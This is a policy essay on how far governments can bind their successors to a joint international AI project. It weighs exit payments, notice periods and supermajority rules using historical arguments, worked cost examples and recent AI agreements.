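In a September 1789 letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another. "The earth belongs in usufruct to the living", he wrote. A usufruct is a right to use property without using it up. From a French table of deaths, he calculated that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. He concluded that no nation could validly extend a debt beyond that term, and that every law and constitution expired then too. If past French kings had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest took all the income from French land, he argued, the living would not have to hand their country to the lenders.

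Jefferson expected the reply that later voters can repeal any law they dislike. He answered that repealing a law is harder than letting it expire, because the people cannot assemble themselves, factions capture legislatures, and every proposal meets obstacles.

Jefferson's argument leaves some room for a joint project, because it concerns generations rather than elections and allows a people to bind itself to a debt for up to 19 years. ITER's 35-year agreement would exceed that limit, but its ten-year minimum term would not.

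An objection to a ten-year term must instead rest on the fact that the same voters may change their minds. The rule that one legislature cannot bind the next protects their freedom to do so. In 1879 the US Supreme Court applied it to an Ohio law that had "permanently established" the town of Canfield as a county seat. The Court held that later legislatures had the same power over the matter as the one that chose Canfield. Posner and Vermeule (2002) discuss the case in *Legislative Entrenchment*, which argues for scrapping the rule. They also describe law professor Julian Eule's theory that Congress is the voters' agent and has authority only until the next election.

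In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied in February 1790 that the living inherit improvements as well as bare earth, and owe something for them. For example, a nation may borrow to repel an invasion and so spare its grandchildren the consequences of defeat. Madison thought fairness required only that the burdens passed on not exceed the benefits. By that standard, a government can fairly owe part of the cost of a working data centre it inherits, but less for an overpriced building site.

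Madison also argued that later voters tacitly consent to the laws they leave standing. Without tacit consent, he argued, even majority rule would collapse, because nobody who came of age after its adoption would have agreed to it. But he inferred consent only "where no positive dissent appears". Electing a government that has promised to leave a project comes close to positive dissent, so tacit consent is a weak argument for holding that government to the project.

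### What a people gains by binding itself

Posner and Vermeule's first reason for allowing entrenchment is that it makes a government's promises credible. Lenders charge a government less interest if its successors cannot easily repudiate the debt. In the earlier data-centre example, a partner stayed out because it expected a reversal. A country that cannot bind its future governments may therefore never get a joint project for later voters to keep or reject.

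Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asked how a constitution can rest on the consent of the governed while pre-empting their later consent. He answered that a democratic people can limit itself, much as Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected that Ulysses knew the song would destroy his judgement, whereas a later majority may simply disagree with an earlier one, and may be right. The comparison fits a joint AI project better when the danger is a temporary panic than when voters know what the project costs and have decided it is not worth the money.

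A different reply is that governments bind their successors all the time. Posner and Vermeule imagine a legislature that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds majority to repeal the ban. They compare it with one that replaces the park's smooth paths with gravel. Both make cycling difficult for a later majority that wants it, but few people would call laying gravel undemocratic.

Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, give the larger example of Social Security, the American public pension system, which President Franklin Roosevelt boasted "no damn politician can ever scrap". No special voting rule protects it, but the programme created and mobilised its own defenders. Levinson and Sachs call this functional entrenchment, and question why the law tolerates it while condemning formal rules that have the same effect. Spreading a project's contracts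 across many states, or paying into its account before an election, would also be functional entrenchment.

The park example supports exit payments better than it supports voting thresholds. A majority that wants cycling enough can pay to pave the gravel. Under a two-thirds rule, a minority of just over a third can block the paving, however much the majority would pay.

Some commitments also protect democracy. In *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes*, Moravcsik studied the 1949–50 negotiations over the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets individuals challenge their governments before an international court. He found that new democracies led the push for binding enforcement because they wanted to restrain any undemocratic government that came after them. Long-established democracies, which had less to fear at home, joined dictatorships in opposing it.

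This evidence comes from a single negotiation, and the argument covers only things that later voters need in order to choose freely, such as courts and fair elections. That excludes a shared data centre, but it might include a rule forbidding members to use the project's models against their domestic opponents.

Critics of entrenchment argue that later governments know more about what society needs. Doran (2018), in *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy*, quotes Eule's complaint that entrenchment "prevents those with the greatest knowledge of societal needs from acting". Other critics fear that a radical majority could entrench its policies while briefly in power. Posner and Vermeule reply that such a majority could already abolish the army or sell off public land cheaply, and that nobody proposes to take those powers away. Their reply shows that democracies already tolerate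 serious risks, but it does not justify adding another.

Doran thinks majority rule cannot settle whether a government may bind its successors, because a later majority lacks full authority if it can be bound, and an earlier majority lacks it if it cannot bind later ones. He would decide case by case. Commitment is valuable when a government borrows, while flexibility seems particularly desirable in national security, where conditions change. A joint AI project has features of both, because partners must invest early in a technology that could look very different two years later.

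### One election and four kinds of protection

*Constitutional Handcuffs* (Albert, 2017) points out that entrenchment is a matter of degree, from provisional to permanent. A hard case shows how much the degree matters. Suppose a country's legislature approved a $5 billion share of a joint AI project, and the expected share has since doubled to $10 billion. The country has paid $3 billion and is due to pay another $1 billion a year for seven years. An opposition party then wins an election on an explicit promise to leave the project.

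| Protection | What the new government can do | Further cost to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Exit payment of $1 billion | Leave at once | $1 billion |
| Two years' notice | Leave halfway through a four-year term | $2 billion |
| Two-thirds vote needed to leave | Leave only with opposition votes | $7 billion if it fails to get them |
| Exit forbidden | Nothing lawful | $7 billion |

**Raising the cost of exit** is easiest to defend. The new government can keep its promise and still save $6 billion. The payment has a fair purpose if it covers what the partners lost by relying on the country. If the charge were $7 billion, the country would save nothing by leaving, even though no rule prevented it from doing so. ITER's exit clause comes close to this by making a departing member pay its whole share of construction. The overrun should not increase the charge, because the legislature never approved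 it. The unpaid part of the original share, $2 billion, would be a reasonable ceiling.

**Delaying exit** gives partners time to find other funding and gives the new government time to check what voters want. An election is poor evidence of what most voters think about a single project. Posner and Vermeule note that a stable majority may not exist. Different majorities might prefer leaving to staying, renegotiating to leaving, and staying to renegotiating, in which case each option would lose a vote to one of the others.

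A two-year notice period lets a new government that promised to withdraw do so before the next election. With a four-year period, opponents of the project would have to win two elections in a row, which is much harder to justify for a project costing $1 billion a year. The Paris Agreement's withdrawal rules kept the United States in the agreement for nearly all of President Trump's first term, which was tolerable mainly because he could reverse American climate policy while he waited.

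Requiring a supermajority for withdrawal could prevent voters from ending the commitment even by electing a new government. If that government held 60% of the seats, the remaining 40% could keep the country paying for seven years. The 2023 US law on withdrawal from NATO is less strict, because it allows withdrawal by an ordinary act of Congress as an alternative to a supermajority.

Legislatures also struggle to make rules that bind their successors. Doran argues that one Congress cannot strictly bind the next in practice, because each house controls its own procedures. In 2011 Congress capped its own spending for ten years but did not try to bind later Congresses strictly, and they relaxed the caps in 2013, 2015 and 2018. A government that could not win a two-thirds vote to leave a project would probably stop paying for it instead.

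Forbidding an ordinary member to leave the project is unacceptable, because voters could never reverse the decision to join. The case for a ban is strongest for the host, which has the other members' property on its soil, but a complete ban would still go further than necessary. The members could forbid the host to seize or disable the equipment and still let it leave.

### Whether broad support at the start is enough

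*Symmetric Entrenchment* (Rappaport and McGinnis 2003) proposes a presumption that an entrenched measure is desirable only if it passed under the same supermajority rule that its repeal would require. A measure that needs two-thirds to pass has to satisfy more people than one that needs only a simple majority, so it is likely to be better, and this compensates for the danger of making it hard to repeal. A legislature that entrenches a policy by a bare majority may only be protecting its own preferences.

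On this test, a government that won approval for a project by 52% to 48% could not require a two-thirds vote to leave it. If the project had needed a two-thirds vote for approval and won it, the same requirement for leaving would pass the test. But Rappaport and McGinnis believe that the American Constitution forbids Congress to entrench ordinary laws even with a two-thirds vote. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013) discusses their earlier work, which defended supermajority rules that a simple majority could still change or waive.

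The test is attractive because it stops a party from making its victories safer than its opponents'. It doesn't fully answer the objection from consent, because later voters took no part in the first vote, however large the majority. Wide support also becomes outdated when costs rise. In the example, even a unanimous legislature would have approved a share of $5 billion, not $10 billion. A two-thirds rule should therefore lapse, or need fresh approval, once costs pass a ceiling that the legislature set at the start.

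Preventing narrow majorities from binding their successors at all would be unrealistic. Governments with small majorities sign contracts that later governments have to honour, and public services would be hard to run without such contracts. Posner and Vermeule point out that a government contract works much like an entrenching law, except that a later legislature needs money rather than extra votes to get out of it.

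A narrow majority should not use these tools to entrench a policy that it has failed to win support for at home. If it expects to lose the next election and agrees to a $7 billion exit charge when its partners would lose only $1 billion from the country's withdrawal, the other $6 billion is a penalty on its domestic opponents. Partners also have reason to refuse such terms, because a new government would feel little obligation to pay.

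### Whether high stakes justify stronger binding

High stakes alone do not justify binding future governments. Supporters of a joint AI project might accept the ordinary rules for a telescope but argue that advanced AI is too dangerous for them. Whether binding is justified depends on which mistake would be worse and how likely each one is. Suppose leaving a sound project would cost $30 billion, and being stuck in a bad one would cost $10 billion. If *p* is the probability that the project is sound, binding the new government is the better choice when 30*p* is greater than 10(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 25%. If both losses were 100 times as large, the threshold would still be 25%.

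Leaving could well be a worse mistake than staying if the project tests dangerous models and a member's departure would let an unsafe one through. An irreversible accident would also take choices away from later voters. Madison made a similar argument for borrowing to repel an invasion, since the later generations who repay the debt also benefit from the defence.

But a project that builds its own models could itself cause the irreversible harm. Its managers might be wrong about the risks, or a supplier or powerful member might have taken control of it for its own ends. The rules that protect the project from reckless governments would then also stop a sensible government from interfering with it. Members unable to leave might lose far more than $10 billion. If the loss were $90 billion, binding future governments would make sense only if the project had at least a 75% chance of being sound.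 A doubling of its cost and the election defeat of a government that supported it are both evidence that the project is unsound.

Protection from later governments might also attract the wrong supporters, because companies will spend more on lobbying for a favourable contract if no later government can cancel it. Posner and Vermeule answer that those companies would then spend less on defending the contract in later years, so total lobbying need not rise. That may be true, but the public would still be stuck with a bad contract for longer.

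Strong binding, such as a long notice period, is therefore easier to justify for sharing warnings about dangerous models, or for guarding the project's models against theft, than for financing ever larger training runs. Members could also agree that a country may demand an immediate pause in a training run it thinks unsafe, even if it still has two years of notice to serve. A hostile government could misuse that power to wreck the project, so each pause would need to be short unless other members agreed to extend it.

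### Reviews, published exit terms and approval at entry

Scheduled reviews would partly answer Jefferson's complaint that laws outlive the support for them. He would have let the agreement lapse unless members renewed it. But Madison warned that rights lose value as an expiry date approaches, and a partner would hesitate to install $1 billion of chips a few months before the project might end. A review every four years could avoid this if the project continued by default. Requiring each member's legislature to hold a recorded vote at each review would prevent its silence from being mistaken for consent.

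A review could also make leaving easier when the original bargain has changed. Eule identified a type of entrenchment that permits change only after a specified event, and members could choose a cost overrun as that event. If an independent auditor found that a member's expected share had risen by more than half, the notice period might fall from two years to six months. The government in the example could then leave after paying about $500 million instead of $2 billion. Partners would bear more risk but would have a strong reason to control costs.

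Published exit terms would help voters make an informed choice. Security may justify keeping a project's models secret, but it hardly justifies hiding the price of leaving. Jefferson thought that a declared limit on debts would put lenders and borrowers "on their guard", and a declared exit charge would have the same effect. A party that promised to leave would have to admit that leaving cost $1 billion, and the government that staying cost $7 billion.

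Requiring legislative approval at entry stops one leader from binding both the legislature and the next government, but it does not mean that later voters have consented. Hathaway argues that an agreement approved by both houses of Congress has more democratic legitimacy than a treaty, because the House of Representatives takes part and a minority cannot block it as easily. When she wrote in 2008, a small group of opponents had held up the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in the Senate since 1994.

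If legislators vote on a popular project and its exit terms together, the project's popularity could hide unpopular terms. They could instead vote separately on the minimum term, the notice period and the largest possible exit payment, so that later voters would know who had agreed to bind them and how much leaving could cost.

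## Applying these protections to a joint AI project

Most of the United States' AI agreements with other governments are political commitments. The oldest are only a few years old. So far, disputes between governments already in office have harmed these agreements more than elections have.

### Agreements governments have already made

The network of national AI safety institutes outlasted the American administration that helped to found it. Its members set it up in 2024, while Joe Biden was president, to compare methods of testing advanced models. After talks in San Diego in December 2025, they removed "safety" from its name and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In 2026 the members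 met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance on testing. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, still lists the United States among the ten members.

The network was easy for a new administration to keep because it has no shared laboratory to pay for, and because the Trump administration could change its emphasis without leaving. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, said in February that the institute would use the network's discussions to advocate for American interests.

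Access to the models was less secure. The Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute new models before release. It had reversed that request by October 2026, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), which relied on a newspaper report. The United States belonged to the network throughout, but its request to a few companies, made without a vote or notice to other members, was enough to threaten the cooperation that British testers needed most.

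The 2025 technology deal between the United States and Britain did worse. It was an informal memorandum covering joint AI research, common standards, nuclear energy and quantum technology, and companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside it. According to Kirkwood (2026), *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, it fell through almost immediately over farm trade, online safety rules and Britain's tax on digital services. Talks restarted in February 2026, but by late October they had only partly revived the deal, and companies had abandoned some of the investment.

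No election caused this, since Trump was president and Labour governed Britain throughout. The new Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, had indicated before taking office that he would drop his predecessor's enthusiasm for technology companies, yet Kirkwood thinks he may make concessions to Trump. The European Union had used Britain's need for a trade deal to make it pay its exit bill, but in the technology deal the link to trade hurt cooperation, because each unrelated dispute gave one side a reason to hold up the research.

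The United States also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in September 2024, under Biden. The convention binds the states that join it, but signing did not make the United States a party. A president who opposes it can leave it unratified and doesn't need to withdraw.

The newest American commitments are with China. In September 2026, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree*, Associated Press). When they met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither government explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen 2026). A successor to either leader could easily drop these promises.

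Europe has gone further towards a joint project. On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. It will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The laboratory will be non-profit, and private partners have promised €800 million over five years (Libnanews, *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, 2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that initial funding is more than €1 billion and that work is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

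France is due to elect a new president that same spring, and Finland a new parliament, so EFAI may face its first changes of government within weeks of opening. Private partners appear to be supplying most of the money, which limits what a hostile government could take away. The public contribution is computing time, and its safety depends on who controls the machines and how long each state has committed them. A state that lends hours on its supercomputer from year to year could give them to its own researchers instead. Private partners can also withdraw, as the abandoned investments in Britain show.

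### What the larger proposals leave out

Researchers have proposed much bigger projects. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a design for a European laboratory. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, sketched a global version in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction. Their treaty would ban large training runs, but it would also create an inspection agency that members would have to fund and cooperate with for years.

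| Proposal | Legal form | Funding | Terms for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| European "CERN for AI" | EU joint undertaking | €30–35 billion over three years, mostly committed at the start | Suspension and expulsion, but no notice period or exit payment |
| Brundage's version | Undecided | No budget; members add computing power in steps | None |
| MIRI draft treaty | Treaty with its own agency | Compulsory dues on a scale based on the UN's | "Extraordinary events", 12 months' notice, and the removal or disabling of AI chips |

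A joint undertaking is a body that the European Union sets up under its own law to run research with companies and member states. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer it because it allows flexible governance, can take money from both governments and companies, and is quick to set up. The joint undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers began work ten months after it was proposed, whereas an organization like the original CERN needs a new treaty and usually takes years. No single new government could abolish a body created by EU law, and the Union's own contribution would come from its seven-year budget. But the plan also relies on large national contributions in the first years, which would still depend on national parliaments.

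The plan notes that funding has to continue after the first three years, and draws on the example of CERN, whose members it says commit for at least seven years. Copying CERN's clause would give less protection than the plan suggests, because CERN's minimum period expired in 1961 and would not bind a country that joined today. The clause would protect an AI laboratory only at the beginning, and not when it later had to replace its hardware.

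Brundage would reduce the damage from a reversal by starting with small commitments. One company might contribute 1% of its computing power, a second would match it, the first would go up to 3%, and so on. Governments could join on the same principle. If one partner dropped out early, the others would have lost little. The protection weakens as the project succeeds, because the members come to depend on a large pool of computing power that any of them could shrink.

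Brundage also suggests conditional commitments, which would take effect only when enough other governments had signed. This helps governments that are afraid to go first, but the drafters would have to decide what happens if membership later falls below the threshold. If every commitment then lapsed, one hostile government could end the project by leaving. Brundage asks how the collaboration could be wound down gracefully but does not answer.

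Brundage mentions Intelsat as another possible model without developing it. The United States and its partners founded Intelsat, a satellite consortium, under interim agreements in 1964 and replaced these with permanent ones in 1973. Under the permanent agreements, each member's investment depended on how much it used the satellites. An AI project could similarly tie each member's payments to its use of the computers. A government that lost interest could then use less and pay less without leaving, although the others would have to cover the difference. A proposal on this model would need to limit how fast a member's share could fall.

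The MIRI draft is the only one of these proposals with detailed exit terms, and they are severe. A member may leave if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, so a hostile president could easily meet the condition. But during the one-year notice period, the country would have to hand over or permanently disable every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. After leaving, it could still face sabotage or military attack if there was credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

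For the United States, this exit charge would include nearly every AI data centre in the country. A government that wanted to leave in order to build more powerful AI would be very unlikely to give them up. It would probably stop cooperating without giving notice, so the treaty would depend on the other members' willingness to use force. The draft is less strict about unpaid dues. Its article on the agency's budget sets no penalty for them, though the agency's council might be able to treat non-payment as a violation.

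*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends a restriction that lasts for a fixed period rather than indefinitely. During that period, a new organization would work out the conditions for safely resuming AI development, and members could withdraw only in extraordinary circumstances. Voters would know how long the restriction would last, but governments would have to agree on what follows it, and by then several may have changed.

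### One project under two agreements

Suppose the United States joins a five-year project that takes effect on 1 July 2027. Its share is $2 billion a year, or $10 billion in total. A president who opposes the project takes office on 20 January 2029.

Design A is a sole executive agreement with annual funding and one year's notice. Design B has the approval of Congress by statute, a three-year minimum term, two years' notice, and $6 billion paid into the project's account at the start. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

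- Each $2 billion instalment falls due on 1 July, from 2027 to 2031, and comes from the budget for the fiscal year then under way, which ends on 30 September.
- The $6 billion in Design B covers the first three instalments, and the new president cannot recover it. The last two need annual appropriations.
- The previous administration pays everything on time.
- The new president gives notice on the first permitted day. The project does not refund money it has received, and the United States never makes up a missed payment.

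| | Design A: executive agreement | Design B: statute and early payment |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest exit | 20 January 2030 | 1 July 2032 |
| **Money delivered if the United States:** | | |
| Withdraws, but pays until it leaves | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| Stays, but Congress provides nothing for fiscal 2029 | $8 billion | $10 billion |
| Stays, but Congress provides nothing for fiscal 2030 | $8 billion | $8 billion |
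| Stays, but the president withholds every payment from inauguration | $4 billion | $6 billion |

The statutory agreement delays the exit by almost two and a half years. But its minimum term and notice period add up to five years, so the United States could not leave until the project had finished. In effect, the agreement forbids exit, which is very hard to justify to voters who elected a president to leave. If the notice period were one year instead of two, the United States could leave on 1 July 2031 after paying $8 billion, still $2 billion more than under the executive agreement.

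The two years of zero funding have different results because early payment protects only the years it covers. If the previous Congress had left the budget unfinished, a new Congress could refuse the fiscal 2029 money without affecting the project, because early payment covers that year. Refusing the following year's money would cost the project $2 billion under either design.

Withholding is the worst case for partners, and the exit clause doesn't help them because the president never uses it. If a hostile president follows the exit terms and pays until the end with probability *h*, and otherwise withholds everything, the expected contribution in billions of dollars is 4 + 2*h* under the executive agreement and 6 + 4*h* under the statutory one. At *h* = 25%, that is $4.5 billion and $7 billion. Even if the president is certain to withhold, the statutory agreement yields $2 billion more, all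 from the early payment.

Early payment also gives the partners more time. If the president withheld all further payments, American money would run out on 30 June 2029 under the executive agreement, just over five months after the inauguration, and a year later under the statutory agreement. But the United States would be risking $6 billion on the first day, instead of $2 billion, on a project that had not yet produced anything.

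The statute might not stop a president from leaving early, since presidents have withdrawn from bodies that Congress voted to join. In this example, it is more dependable as a way to authorize the early payment. Neither design secures export licences.

### How AI differs from a reactor or a space station

Hardware would wear out or become obsolete during the project. Petropoulos and colleagues assume that AI chips last four years on average, and would spend about €25 billion of their budget on data centres. In the example, chips bought on 1 July 2027 would reach that age in July 2031. The project would then need replacements for its final year, and a hostile president would already have been in office for almost two and a half years.

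Chip ageing complicates the case for paying early. If the project spent all $6 billion on chips in 2027, it would own them before anyone could refuse a licence, but they would all age together. If it kept most of the money for later, it could buy better chips but would need the new president's permission to import American ones. The project could instead buy some chips at the start and take delivery of a large second order in late 2028, before the inauguration. The second order should last until late 2032, after the project ends. Under the executive agreement, however, the project would have received only $4 billion by late 2028, leaving less for that order.

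Private developers already build the most advanced AI models. No company could have offered Congress an alternative to the space station in 1993, but a president who wanted to leave an AI project could argue that American companies were doing the same work without public money. An election that ended the government's support for the project might also end the companies' support. Brundage suggests that companies might join to avoid being heavily regulated or nationalised. A candidate who promised to do neither would remove that motive, so private contributions would be poor protection against the loss of public ones.

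**Military value** gives powerful ministries a reason to keep cooperating. In September 2026, while the civilian technology deal was still unsettled, the British and American defence departments announced a partnership on AI and autonomous systems that includes work on protecting critical infrastructure (Business Quarter, *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure*, 2026). A joint project with defence uses might likewise keep some support within a government that disliked the rest of it. But its members would be more reluctant to share results, and a president could more easily cite national security to justify cutting off the others. Brundage would prefer a civilian project, but is unsure whether to exclude all military work or allow defensive work.

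**Access during the notice period** is a greater risk for an AI project than for a fusion reactor, where a departing member learns little that it could use against the others. A government serving two years' notice on an AI project might be preparing a rival one, and as a full member it could keep collecting model designs, security details and perhaps the models themselves until the day it left. A long notice period protects the project's money, but it could also give a departing member more time to gather secrets.

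If the project suspended a departing member's access as soon as the member gave notice, its government would have little reason to keep paying. A better starting point is the European plan's two tiers of membership, although Petropoulos and colleagues do not apply them to withdrawal. Full members would have access to the most sensitive work, while partial members would contribute less and see only lower-security research. A departing member could move to the lower tier when it gave notice. It could still use finished models remotely and receive safety warnings, but it would get no new model files or training methods. If a later government revoked the notice, the member would regain full access.

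Brundage's plan to divide technical secrets among separate teams would help too, since no member's staff could leave with all of them. This might slow the research, and Brundage concedes that it could also make the project harder for outsiders to trust. The members would have to agree on these rules before anyone wanted to leave, because a restriction added later would look like a punishment and could give the departing government an excuse to stop paying.

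### Prospects in Congress after the 2026 elections

Design B needs a law, which would probably need 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills until January 2029.

There is a reasonable case for optimism. Trump has repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements for AI developers, but Reuters reported in October 2026 that his position seemed to be shifting. His new AI task force had just told developers to report security incidents, and he had dropped the objection to British testing. The channel with China shows that he will make at least modest AI agreements with a rival. Brundage pointed out before Trump's second term began that Trump likes striking deals. Potential partners also seem interested. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries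 and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international body to oversee it.

Divided government could make an agreement last longer. A law that a Democratic Congress passed and a Republican president signed would have supporters in both parties, unlike the Iran deal. Whichever party won in 2028, some of its leaders would have to explain why they had changed their minds if the party wanted to abandon the agreement.

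The sceptical case is stronger, at least for a project on this scale. Trump's AI agreements with Britain and China have been memorandums and joint statements, which need no vote and which he can drop in a trade dispute. Even Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who propose far-reaching controls in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, acknowledged that the political will for them did not yet exist. They wrote that before the midterm elections, but Trump still decides whether to sign or veto bills.

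Money is a further obstacle. A $6 billion payment would be about 35 times what Congress provided for ITER in 2026. Members of Congress who supported a joint project might still prefer to fund American laboratories, or to keep the power to stop paying if the project went badly.

The timetable is also tight. The ITER agreement took effect about 26 months after Congress authorized the negotiations, even though the United States had already been in the talks for two years. If the new Congress passed a similar law in its first week and the remaining steps took as long as ITER's, the project would start in March 2029, two months after the hostile president's inauguration. An executive agreement could be ready much sooner.

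It seems more realistic to expect a law in 2027 or 2028 that authorizes a modest testing institute and sets conditions for a larger project. That law would probably leave the money to annual votes, as the ITER law did. In the worked example, a law without early payment would deliver $4 billion if the new president withheld the rest, the same amount as the executive agreement.
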